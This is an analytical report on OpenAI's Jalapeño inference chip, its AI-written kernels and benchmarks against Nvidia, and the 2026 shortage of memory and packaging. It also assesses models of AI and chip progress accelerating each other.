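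The calculation does understate AI's value in two ways. First, AI can also shorten the work after tape-out, especially programming and debugging. Second, the development of successive chips overlaps. OpenAI was well into designing its second generation in August 2026, before it had deployed the first. A company that designs quickly can release chips more often, and it can wait longer before settling on an architecture, so that the chip suits more recent models.

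### Kernels written by AI

A new chip needs kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation efficiently. One such operation is attention, in which a model relates a token to earlier ones. Nvidia's customers can use kernels and tools built around its CUDA software over many years, which is a major reason they find it hard to leave. OpenAI had to build kernels and tools for Jalapeño from scratch.

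OpenAI's engineers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to write many of the kernels. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the team got three open models running at high performance within two months, although none had been in the original production plan. One was DeepSeek R1, which uses a form of attention that OpenAI had no kernels of its own for. According to Shan and colleagues, Codex wrote those kernels without help from the company's kernel engineers. At some settings, throughput more than doubled in less than two weeks.

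On selected parts of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than versions by human experts. These parts were attention and the mixture-of-experts blocks, which use only some of the model's parameters for each token. The gain for the whole model would be smaller. If the selected parts originally took 60% of the running time, the new running time would be:

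- 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.80 of the original, or 1.25 times as fast overall
- 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 1.8 = 0.73 of the original, or 1.36 times as fast overall

The experts also had little time with the new chip, so their kernels may have left more room for improvement than mature Nvidia code would. Even so, a gain of this size would probably be worth more than the smaller arithmetic circuits, and OpenAI can apply it to chips it has already made.

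OpenAI's engineers designed the hardware with AI-written software in mind. On most accelerators, the software schedules each transfer from memory. Jalapeño depends more on prefetching, in which the chip requests data before it is needed. Good prefetching avoids some fixed delays, but Shan and colleagues call it less predictable and "more difficult to reason about". They expect Codex to handle this by trying many versions of a kernel and measuring each on the chip. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* describes the same approach but calls the immature software a weak point.

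This approach could leave OpenAI with code that its own engineers struggle to follow, since some kernels run to about 3,000 lines of low-level instructions. OpenAI relies on correctness checks and a tool that looks for programming errors. Shan and colleagues also confirmed that models scored about as well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when run on Jalapeño as on Nvidia chips. These tests are good evidence that the kernels usually give the right results, but they do not show whether a person could repair a kernel by hand. Short mathematics problems may also miss the kind of error that AIChipBench found only in longer runs.

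If AI can write good kernels for any new chip within weeks, Nvidia's software becomes much less of a barrier to its competitors. Shan and colleagues call that barrier "potentially dead". Three models on one chip are not enough to establish this, particularly as the company that wrote the kernels also designed the chip. But AI's kernel writing could do more than its other contributions to Jalapeño to reduce OpenAI's dependence on a single supplier.

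### Performance against Blackwell and Rubin

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, and compared it with Nvidia's GB200 (Blackwell) and GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) systems. The tests used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. OpenAI calculated throughput per watt using each chip's power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300.

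| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño's peak work per watt, relative to Nvidia's | Fastest full response, Jalapeño | Fastest full response, Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9× | 1.03 s | 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7× | 1.65 s | 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5× | 1.56 s | 5.31 s |

OpenAI also published much larger ratios, including a 104-fold advantage in throughput on DeepSeek R1 when both systems produce tokens for each user at the GB300's maximum speed. At that speed the GB300 serves very few requests at once, so the ratio is not very informative about ordinary use.

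The figures in the table leave out speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Nvidia's systems already support it, but Jalapeño's software did not yet in these tests. ServeTheHome reports that when the GB300 used the technique on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead in work per watt fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times. OpenAI expects the technique to make Jalapeño's responses three to five times faster at the same efficiency.

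Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's lab, but the numbers came from OpenAI. They had not seen results on their preferred test, which uses long, many-turn conversations and puts more strain on the rest of the system. They also consider the comparison with Blackwell unfair because Jalapeño uses HBM4, the same generation of memory as Rubin, which was already reaching customers in August. They estimate that a rack of Rubin GPUs does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a rack of GB200s.

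Jalapeño did more work per megawatt than Rubin, even though Rubin used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not. The two were almost equal on cost. Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño's August results with Nvidia's July results, both from early samples with unfinished software. Nvidia has probably improved its software since then. OpenAI also had a corrected version of its chip in the factory, which Shan and colleagues expect to do about 25% more work per watt. Jalapeño's lead, measured on three older models, is promising but may not last.

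Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Blackwell, but its AI-designed circuits can account for only a little of that lead, because they saved about a tenth of the area of some units. Most of the gain must come from the architecture people chose and from the newer memory and newer manufacturing process that OpenAI bought.

### What the chip needs from other companies

TSMC manufactures Jalapeño's main die in N3P, a 3-nanometre process that it also uses for Rubin. The die is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one piece. TSMC's CoWoS packaging joins it to the six stacks of HBM4, which Shan and colleagues think Samsung probably supplies. The racks also need Broadcom's network switches and AMD's processors. OpenAI has replaced Nvidia as the designer of some of its chips, but Jalapeño and Rubin compete for the same factory capacity.

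OpenAI's figures make it possible to estimate how far Jalapeño stretches that capacity. Multiplying its work per watt on DeepSeek R1 by the power ratings gives about 13,700 tokens per second for a Jalapeño and 16,500 for a GB300, so each Jalapeño does about 17% less work. But a GB300 package contains two large processor dies and eight memory stacks. The work per component is:

- per processor die: 13,700 for Jalapeño and 8,250 for the GB300, a gain of 66%
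- per memory stack: 2,280 for Jalapeño and 2,060 for the GB300, a gain of 11%

On Kimi K2.5, Jalapeño's peak throughput per memory stack is only about 2% higher than Blackwell Ultra's, so it is hardly better where memory is the constraint, as it was for much of the industry in 2026. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI designed for work per watt because electricity was its tightest constraint, and by that measure the chip is a success. These comparisons are rough because the two chips use different generations of memory and manufacturing process.

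OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems. Each system of 128 chips and their host computers draws about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power about 625 systems, or 80,000 chips with 480,000 memory stacks. Nvidia's Rubin racks used more memory stacks than that every month by the end of 2026.

Jalapeño will supply only part of OpenAI's compute for some time. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027. OpenAI says it will continue to deploy Nvidia's accelerators widely for training and inference. According to TechInsights, their partnership may account for up to $600 billion of compute by 2030. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, also lists AMD, Cerebras, Amazon's cloud business and several others as suppliers. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar,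 2026), she expects greater efficiency to increase the total use of compute, so a more efficient chip may not reduce OpenAI's orders.

### AI companies as chip designers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have designed their own AI chips, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it wanted to design chips in-house. These companies want to lower their costs, secure more compute and depend less on Nvidia. TechInsights notes that having their own chips also strengthens their position when they negotiate with Nvidia.

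The potential savings are large compared with the cost of designing a chip. If Jalapeño's design cost about half a billion dollars, cutting OpenAI's planned 2026 compute spending by 1% would pay for it. Part of the saving comes from replacing Nvidia's profit margin with Broadcom's, which Shan and colleagues describe as lower but still high.

But designing an accelerator takes more than money and a good reason to try. Shan and colleagues say that Meta's and Microsoft's accelerator programs have struggled to get off the ground despite starting much earlier. Skilled chip designers are scarce, and AI may help most by easing that shortage. OpenAI has advertised for a *Software Engineer, Silicon Design Methodology* to build tools that let "a small silicon team" develop complex chips. If such tools work, more AI companies could afford to design accelerators.

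Few of those chips would be available to anyone else. Ho told Axios that OpenAI needs so many Jalapeños that it can't imagine when it could sell them to others. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the chips. The two statements are compatible if Microsoft, one of OpenAI's data-center partners, buys the chips to run OpenAI's models. Smaller companies that cannot design their own accelerators would still have to buy from Nvidia or rent from a cloud provider, while OpenAI and other large developers took a growing share of TSMC's capacity for chips they don't sell to others.

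## The 2026 shortage of memory and packaging for AI chips

Jalapeño needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and capacity on TSMC's packaging lines, and both were hard to get in 2026. SK hynix, one of the three companies that make HBM, told investors in October that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply, as 董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Ordinary memory also ran short because the same companies make both kinds, and phone and laptop prices rose.

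### Why accelerators need high-bandwidth memory

In a typical computer, the memory chips sit on a circuit board some distance from the processor, and relatively few wires connect them. To make HBM, a manufacturer thins the memory dies, stacks 8 or 12 of them and runs vertical wires through the silicon. One stack of HBM4, the generation that Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin use, has 2,048 data connections. Shan and colleagues infer that each connection in Jalapeño carries about 10 gigabits per second, which gives:

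- 2,048 × 10 gigabits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 2.56 terabytes per second for each stack
- 6 × 2.56 = 15.4 terabytes per second for the chip

A typical laptop memory module has 64 data connections, each running at about 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of 0.05 terabytes per second. One HBM stack therefore has the bandwidth of about 50 modules. With ordinary memory, an accelerator would spend most of its time waiting for a model's parameters. A few designers, such as Cerebras, keep the data in memory on the processor, but on-chip memory takes up far more silicon per gigabyte.

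An ordinary circuit board can't carry the thousands of fine wires that connect an AI processor to its memory, so TSMC's CoWoS process mounts both on a thin base with much denser wiring. An accelerator maker therefore needs packaging capacity as well as memory, and a shortage of either delays finished chips.

### How HBM takes capacity from ordinary memory

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, the three HBM makers, also make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in phones, laptops and servers. An HBM stack consists of DRAM dies, so both products need the same clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. The market research firm IDC traced the shortage to the three companies' decision to give more of this limited space to HBM, according to Slashdot's *AI's Hunger For Memory Chips Could Shrink Smartphone and PC Sales*. SK hynix had told investors in October 2025 that its priority for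 HBM was "creating constraints in the supply of general-purpose memory chips", as quoted in The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025).

By the industry's usual rule of thumb, a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times the wafer area of a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. HBM dies need extra room for the vertical wires, and one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of being good, only about 89% of stacks (0.99^12) will work. At the three-to-one ratio, a plant that moves 30 of every 100 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM gives up 30 units of ordinary memory for 10 units of HBM, so its total output falls by a fifth.

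HBM is only part of the explanation. Prices also rose for NAND flash, which stores files when the power is off and is not part of an HBM stack. AI data centers also buy large amounts of flash and ordinary server memory. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) lists both alongside HBM4 as sources of SK hynix's growth. Phone makers were therefore bidding against AI companies for some of the same products.

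Ordinary memory became more profitable than HBM, which gave memory makers a reason to move wafers back to ordinary DRAM. Accelerator makers therefore had to pay more to keep their HBM. In September, Micron told investors that steep price rises for its 2027 HBM were narrowing the profitability gap (鲍, 2026, *美光电话会*).

### Why new capacity takes years

The memory makers are building new plants, but judging by SK hynix's schedules, a plant takes roughly three years to go from groundbreaking to full output. SK hynix broke ground on its first plant at Yongin, south of Seoul, in early 2025. Its clean room is due to open in early 2027, according to The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion*. The company must then install the machines and raise output, which can take more than a year. M15X, another SK hynix plant, began operating in the autumn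 of 2025 and was due to reach full capacity only at the end of 2026, as 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*.

SK hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply until 2030 because plants take time to build and each new manufacturing process is harder than the last, according to 杨 (2026) in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. As a memory seller, SK hynix benefits when buyers expect scarcity, so its forecast may be too pessimistic. IDC, which sells no memory, expects the shortage to ease from the second half of 2028, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*.

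Memory makers also remember earlier gluts, when they built too much and prices collapsed. SK hynix is building the shells of its new plants early, but it plans to open the clean rooms in phases and install machines only as demand requires. This lowers the risk of another glut, but buyers are also unlikely to see a sudden flood of cheap memory.

Packaging capacity can grow faster. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) puts the wait for packaging equipment at seven to nine months or more. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) estimates that TSMC will be able to package 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and reports plans for 260,000 by 2028. Even so, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Some customers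 have turned to other packaging companies, such as Amkor.

If TSMC reaches 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, its packaging capacity will have grown by about half in a year. SK hynix expects the amount of DRAM that customers can obtain to grow by only about 25% in 2027. The comparison is imperfect, since HBM is growing faster than other DRAM and larger packages mean fewer accelerators per wafer. But it suggests memory will remain scarce for longer than packaging.

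### What the shortage did to prices, phones and computers

By August 2026, phone makers' memory costs had more than quadrupled in a year, according to IDC (2026). Most of the increase became profit. SK hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit. The gross margin of the Micron unit that sells memory for cars and other embedded uses rose from 26% to 79% in a year, although few of its products are used in AI data centers.

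The table gives IDC's forecasts from December 2026, with 2025 figures for comparison. 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) reports the phone figures in the most detail. The 2025 PC total and the phone prices for 2025 and 2026 are calculated from IDC's percentages.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average phone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
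| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

The shortage was worse than in IDC's pessimistic scenario of December 2025, which had phone shipments falling by 5.2% and PC shipments by 8.9% in 2026. IDC now expects both to fall by about 14%. Phone shipments fell by a record 22% in the third quarter, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

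Cheap phones account for most of the loss, because memory makes up a larger share of their cost and their makers have thin margins. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. As these models disappear, the average price in the table also rises, so the price of a given phone will usually rise less than the averages suggest. IDC expects each major brand to raise prices by 10–30%. Apple's shipments should fall by only 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones.

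### How the scarcest part limits output

Every accelerator needs a processor, a package and a full set of memory stacks, so the part in shortest supply sets the number a company can build. Suppose that in one month a company's wafers yield 400,000 good processor dies, its packaging partner can handle 350,000 units, and memory makers deliver 1.8 million stacks. Each accelerator has one die and six stacks. Its output is the smallest of three numbers:

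- processor dies: 400,000
- packaging: 350,000
- memory: 1,800,000 ÷ 6 = 300,000

The company can build 300,000 accelerators, which leaves 100,000 good dies without memory. The table shows how this would change if the company improved one thing at a time. Counts are in thousands, and compute is relative to the starting point.

| Change | Dies | Packaging | Memory for | Accelerators built | Compute |
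|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 350 | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| Smaller die, so more per wafer | 440 | 350 | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| Each chip does 10% more work | 400 | 350 | 300 | 300 | 110% |
| 20% more memory stacks | 400 | 350 | 360 | 350 | 117% |
| 8 layers per stack instead of 12 | 400 | 350 | 450 | 350 | up to 117% |

Making a die smaller does not increase the number of accelerators. This matters for AI-assisted chip design because OpenAI's models mostly made Jalapeño's circuits smaller. Designers can still use the saved space for more arithmetic units, as in the row where each chip does 10% more work, but those units help only with tasks that are not already waiting for data from memory. Dies may also be the scarcest part for a company that has plenty of memory under contract. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity was also short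 in September.

The change to 8 layers in the example is based on requests from some of SK hynix's customers for shorter stacks. The company says they want to build more accelerators from a limited supply. The example's 1.8 million 12-layer stacks contain 21.6 million layers, enough for 2.7 million 8-layer stacks. Packaging then limits production to 350,000 accelerators. Each accelerator would have a third less memory if each layer held the same amount, but newer layers can hold more. Eight 4-gigabyte layers make a 32-gigabyte stack, compared with 36 gigabytes for twelve 3-gigabyte layers.

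Architects can help ease a memory shortage by choosing shorter or fewer memory stacks and by compressing data, as Google's TurboQuant does. These choices save more memory than a neater processor layout would, so AI tools for architecture and software are better suited to help with this shortage than tools like AlphaChip, which arrange a chip's blocks.

### Whether electricity is now the tighter limit

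Many people in the industry say the real limit is electric power. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI is short of data-center power rather than money or floor space, and they quote Nvidia's presentation at the Hot Chips conference: "The data center is power limited today." A data center can install new accelerators much faster than a utility can extend the grid to it. Instead of waiting for the grid, some operators generate electricity on site with gas turbines. Colossus 2, the large data center in Memphis, relies heavily on them because its grid connection is far behind schedule.

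There is good reason to believe this about OpenAI, which designed Jalapeño to get the most work from each watt. But Shan and colleagues compare power with money and floor space, not with the supply of chips. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the argument. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, uses it to persuade customers that a cheaper but less efficient chip is a false economy.

The example can also include power as a fourth input. A Jalapeño system draws about 160 kilowatts for 128 chips, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip including the host computers. At that rate, 300,000 new accelerators a month need 375 megawatts. If operators can connect only 300 megawatts of new capacity, they can switch on 240,000 accelerators, and the other 60,000 must wait. More memory would not help, but a design that drew 1 kilowatt per chip would let them run all 300,000.

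If power were the limit for everyone, unused accelerators would pile up and buyers would not pay four times as much for memory. A power shortage probably does account for some of the buying, because an operator with a fixed supply of electricity can do more work by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. But it doesn't explain why customers would accept shorter memory stacks in order to build more accelerators, which makes little sense for a company without the power to run them.

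Whether power or chips are the tighter limit depends on the company and the year. In 2026, power was probably the tighter limit for OpenAI and other large buyers with big chip orders, especially at sites still waiting for a grid connection, while chips were the tighter limit for companies without reserved memory. Chips may become the tighter limit for large buyers too. SK hynix's finance chief, Woo Hyun Kim, expects the power that the big cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027, while Micron expects memory to be scarcer in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. This forecast is plausible but uncertain, because both companies sell memory and a contract for power does not guarantee a working connection.

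The value of a better chip depends on whether a company is short of power or memory. Jalapeño does much more work per watt than Blackwell Ultra, which helps a company short of power, but it does only slightly more per memory stack, so it is little help when memory is scarce.

### How AI companies secure supply, and who goes short

Large buyers have responded by committing to purchases years ahead. SK hynix had long-term contracts with about 10 customers in July 2026 and 14 by October, including the largest cloud companies. The contracts usually run for five years. The price follows the market within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits that make their orders hard to cancel.

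These contracts cover more than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company also describes its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes orders customers are still negotiating. Buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need, so the contracts are the better measure of demand.

Micron has gone further by signing 26 "take-or-pay" agreements, which require customers to pay for the agreed amount even if they no longer want the memory. The agreements are worth about $150 billion in future sales, and some run to 2031. Customers have backed them with $32 billion in financial commitments, mostly cash deposits. These customers have already claimed more than 75% of Micron's output for 2027, and most of its current negotiations are about 2028.

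By paying these deposits, AI companies and other large customers are in effect investing in their suppliers. Micron plans capital spending of about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second half, with most of the increase going into new buildings. Its finance chief, Mark Murphy, says the long contracts give the company enough certainty to start building plants so far in advance. The contracts should therefore add to supply eventually, but they mainly determine who gets the existing output until the plants open. IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders already take up about half of the available DRAM and flash capacity.

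In return, buyers take on the risk that if demand for AI slowed, they would still owe money for memory they could not use. Analysts raised this risk in July, when they asked SK hynix about technology companies that were slowing their data-center commitments. The company replied that these customers were making fuller use of what they had already built, and its order book has grown since then.

Large customers also have an advantage at TSMC, whose most advanced factories are mostly in Taiwan. Nvidia and Apple take most of its advanced manufacturing and packaging capacity. Amazon has recently obtained more 3-nanometre capacity for Annapurna, its chip-design unit, as it sent more of its own AI chip designs for manufacture.

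Apple and Samsung had secured parts up to 24 months ahead. IDC expects them to gain smartphone market share, along with Huawei in China, and expects some small Android brands that sell cheap phones to leave the market. The shortage has still affected Apple and Samsung, and *Memory shortages squeeze smartphone shipments* (Liang, 2026) mentions reports that both were considering memory from Chinese suppliers.

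Smaller chip designers are in a similar position to the small phone brands. Chen (2026) reports in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* that the shortage has spread to older manufacturing processes and ordinary packaging, and that some designers now have customer orders but no factory capacity to fill them. This limits what design agents can do for newcomers. A startup that used them to design a large accelerator in three months at the end of 2026 would find that other companies had already claimed three-quarters of Micron's output for 2027 and more than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. To secure memory, it would have had to reserve it before the design existed and pay a deposit that few startups could afford.

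## The theory that AI and better chips could speed each other up

Better chips make AI more capable, and more capable AI could design better chips. If each round of improvement came faster than the last, even small gains in chip design would eventually have large effects. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) examines when this would happen. It is a rough research note for Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its argument concerns a future in which AI does all the research, and chip design is still far from that point.

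### Three feedback loops

A companion essay, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), describes three ways in which AI could improve AI:

- In the software feedback loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software.
- In the chip technology feedback loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories produces better chips.
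- In the chip production feedback loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories, and also mine and transport the raw materials.

The table gives Forethought's rough estimates. The last column shows how much each loop could multiply effective compute before reaching physical limits. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra hardware.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow |
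|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10^5, using energy captured on Earth |

These odds leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the real chances are lower. They also apply to each loop by itself. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% if the software and chip technology loops run together, and at 90% if all three do. It uses the term "intelligence explosion" for the rapid progress that could follow.

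Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies already have the data and access they need to automate it. Chip research is more varied, and much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices outside AI companies. Its experiments also happen in the physical world, so an AI would get slower feedback. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots.

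Developments in 2026 fit this order. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. In chip verification, only 9% of the participants in Siemens EDA's survey described their use of AI as broadly integrated. The gap is wide, although the two figures measure different things.

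### When progress accelerates

A simple growth model shows what acceleration requires. Let A be the quality of chips, such as the amount of arithmetic they do per dollar, and let R be research effort. The growth rate of A is then:

growth rate = k × R^a × A^(−b)

The constant k sets the scale. The exponent a measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. If a is smaller, some of the extra effort is wasted because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder progress becomes as chips improve and the easy discoveries run out.

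While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does the research, better chips can run more AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A, and absorbing the constant of proportion into k, gives:

growth rate = k × A^(a − b)

Progress therefore accelerates only if a is larger than b. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.2, doubling chip quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(0.6 − 0.2) = 2^0.4, or about 1.32, so progress is about 32% faster. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, the factor is 2^(−0.4), or about 0.76, so progress is about 24% slower.

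The table follows both cases through five doublings of chip quality, assuming that the first takes two years.

| Doubling | Years if a − b = 0.4 | Years if a = b | Years if a − b = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Second | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Third | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Fifth | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| All five | 6.2 | 10.0 | 18.8 |

In the last column, chips keep improving, but more and more slowly. The slowdown might not be obvious at first, because replacing people with a much larger number of AI researchers would make the growth rate jump before it began to decline. A burst of progress just after automation would therefore be weak evidence that acceleration will continue.

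### Research returns in semiconductors

The best historical evidence on a and b comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effective number of researchers behind this growth by dividing the total research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly skilled workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year, while transistor counts kept growing at about 35% a year.

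An 18-fold rise in effort for the same rate of progress looks like bad news for the theory. But transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the same period, so difficulty grew much more slowly than the chips improved. In the model, growth stays steady only if the gain from extra research exactly offsets the added difficulty:

a × 6.8% = b × 35%, so a ÷ b ≈ 5

If a fivefold ratio continued to hold and AI research effort grew as fast as chip quality, effort would easily outrun difficulty.

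The ratio depends on which research is included. By Bloom and colleagues' narrowest industry-wide measure, effort rose only eightfold, which gives a ratio of about 7. For Intel alone it rose 347-fold, which gives about 2.6, but Intel's figure exaggerates the trend because it did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. All of these ratios are well above 1. Moore's law has slowed since 2014, which lowers the ratio. But if effort kept rising at the old rate, transistor growth would have to fall to about 7% a year to bring the ratio down to 1.

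Davidson and colleagues call this ratio r and also start from about 5, using a chip's arithmetic per dollar instead of its transistor count. They then make several adjustments:

- AI can supply the thinking but not the laboratory equipment. Assuming that thinking accounts for 60% of research inputs, r falls to 3.
- Better chips allow developers to train smarter AI as well as run more copies of it, which raises r to about 6.
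- The easiest discoveries have gone, which lowers r to about 4.
- Chips are approaching the limits of current technology, which lowers r further, though they think it stays comfortably above 1.

The first adjustment matches the accelerating case in the table. If a is 1 and b is 0.2 for research as a whole, and AI contributes 60% of that research, the effective value of a is 0.6.

The 60% is an assumption and the doubling for smarter AI is a judgement, but the conclusion does not depend heavily on either. Without the doubling, and with the same one-third reduction for lost easy discoveries, r would be 5 × 0.6 × ⅔ = 2, and the share of thinking would have to fall below 30% for r to drop below 1. The estimate depends more on the assumption that AI can keep adding useful thought while the amount of equipment stays the same.

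A common objection, raised in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, is that chip designers have long used demanding software that runs faster on better chips, yet chip progress has never run out of control. This is consistent with the model, because those tools did only a small part of the research. If they contributed 10% of it, the effective value of a would be 0.1, below the 0.2 for b, and progress would have slowed unless companies hired more people. The 18-fold rise shows that they did.

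### Delays in manufacturing

In the model, every improvement immediately speeds up the next one, but real chips have to be manufactured first. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the length of each cycle matters as much as the size of each gain.

Ord illustrates this with an idea from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI did all the work behind Moore's law, each doubling of chip speed would halve the time until the next. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one, the third half a year, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The pattern must break down because a factory needs some time to make chips. Ord proves that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time if each round takes at least some minimum time, however much is gained per round.

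A minimum time per chip generation can slow the loop considerably without stopping it. If each doubling in the table's accelerating case is one generation of chips, and no generation can take less than a year, the first three doublings are unaffected but each later one takes a full year. Ten doublings take about 12 years, compared with 8 if there were no minimum and 20 if there were no acceleration. Progress settles at twice its starting pace, and could go faster only if each generation brought a larger gain than the one before.

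A year per generation would be fast, since OpenAI's Jalapeño takes about three years to go from concept to volume production. However, companies can start work on one generation before finishing the last, and new chips quickly become a large part of the world's supply. The stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year.

Forethought replies that AI would start with the changes that take the least time. Existing factories can often make a new chip design, whereas improving ASML's lithography machines means building new ones and installing them in factories. Forethought's claim that production of a new design can often start "without delay" is too optimistic, because about a year passed between Rubin's tape-out and its first revenue. But a year is still much shorter than the decades Ord thinks it could take to design a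 successor to EUV lithography.

It is uncertain how much AI could gain from chip design alone. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that large structural improvements remain untried because companies avoid risky designs and academics favour clever ideas that rarely reach products. It proposes a system in which language models suggest architectures and software evaluates thousands of them a week. Architect Labs' Frostbite is an early attempt at something similar, but it exists only as a layout. The gains in manufactured chips are much smaller so far. OpenAI's models reduced the area of some of Jalapeño's circuits by roughly 10%. If a whole chip were 10% better, it could supply at most 10% more AI research. With a at 0.6, progress would be 1.1^0.6, or about 1.06, times as fast before any loss from added difficulty.

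Simulation is the other main reply, since engineers who test an idea in software do not have to wait for a factory. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) traces such tools from automatic logic checks in the 1980s to today's agents, and finds no controlled evidence that they sped up whole projects as much as they sped up particular steps. AlphaChip's proxy cost was also a poor guide to the timing of finished layouts, even though all of the later checks were done in software. Simulation is likely to be even less reliable for new materials and manufacturing processes, where engineers do not yet know all the relevant physics.

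Chip production faces the longest delays. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that loops outside software may take five to 20 years rather than a few months. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* is more sceptical. It suggests that even if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed, chip production might account for less than 1% of AI's self-improvement. That estimate is compatible with Forethought's view if capable robots are a long way off, because Forethought's production loop depends on them.

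The argument for acceleration is that twice as many such robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and if they also improve their own design, output more than doubles. As evidence that physical things can multiply quickly, Forethought notes that fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number within days. It concedes that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software as a chip can. Unlike fruit flies, advanced chips also depend on a lithography machine that only one company knows how to build.

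### Research inputs that cannot replace each other

A harder problem for the theory is that thinking and experiments may not be interchangeable. Davidson and colleagues' estimate for chips implies that ten times as much thinking still speeds up research considerably when the number of experiments stays fixed. But if a company's research factory can test 100 ideas a year, and AI raises the number of ideas from 100 to 1,000, the factory still tests only 100, just as an accelerator maker short of memory can't use extra processor dies. The company gains if AI can pick out the best ideas, but lengthening the list further helps less and less. Eventually the effective value of *a* falls towards zero. With *b* at 0.2, each doubling of chip quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, so progress slows.

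The evidence comes mostly from software research, where experiments need compute. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause explosive AI progress if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody yet knows whether they do. Better chips would ease that constraint by making each experiment cheaper. The software and hardware feedback loops could therefore support each other, although the hardware gains would arrive more slowly.

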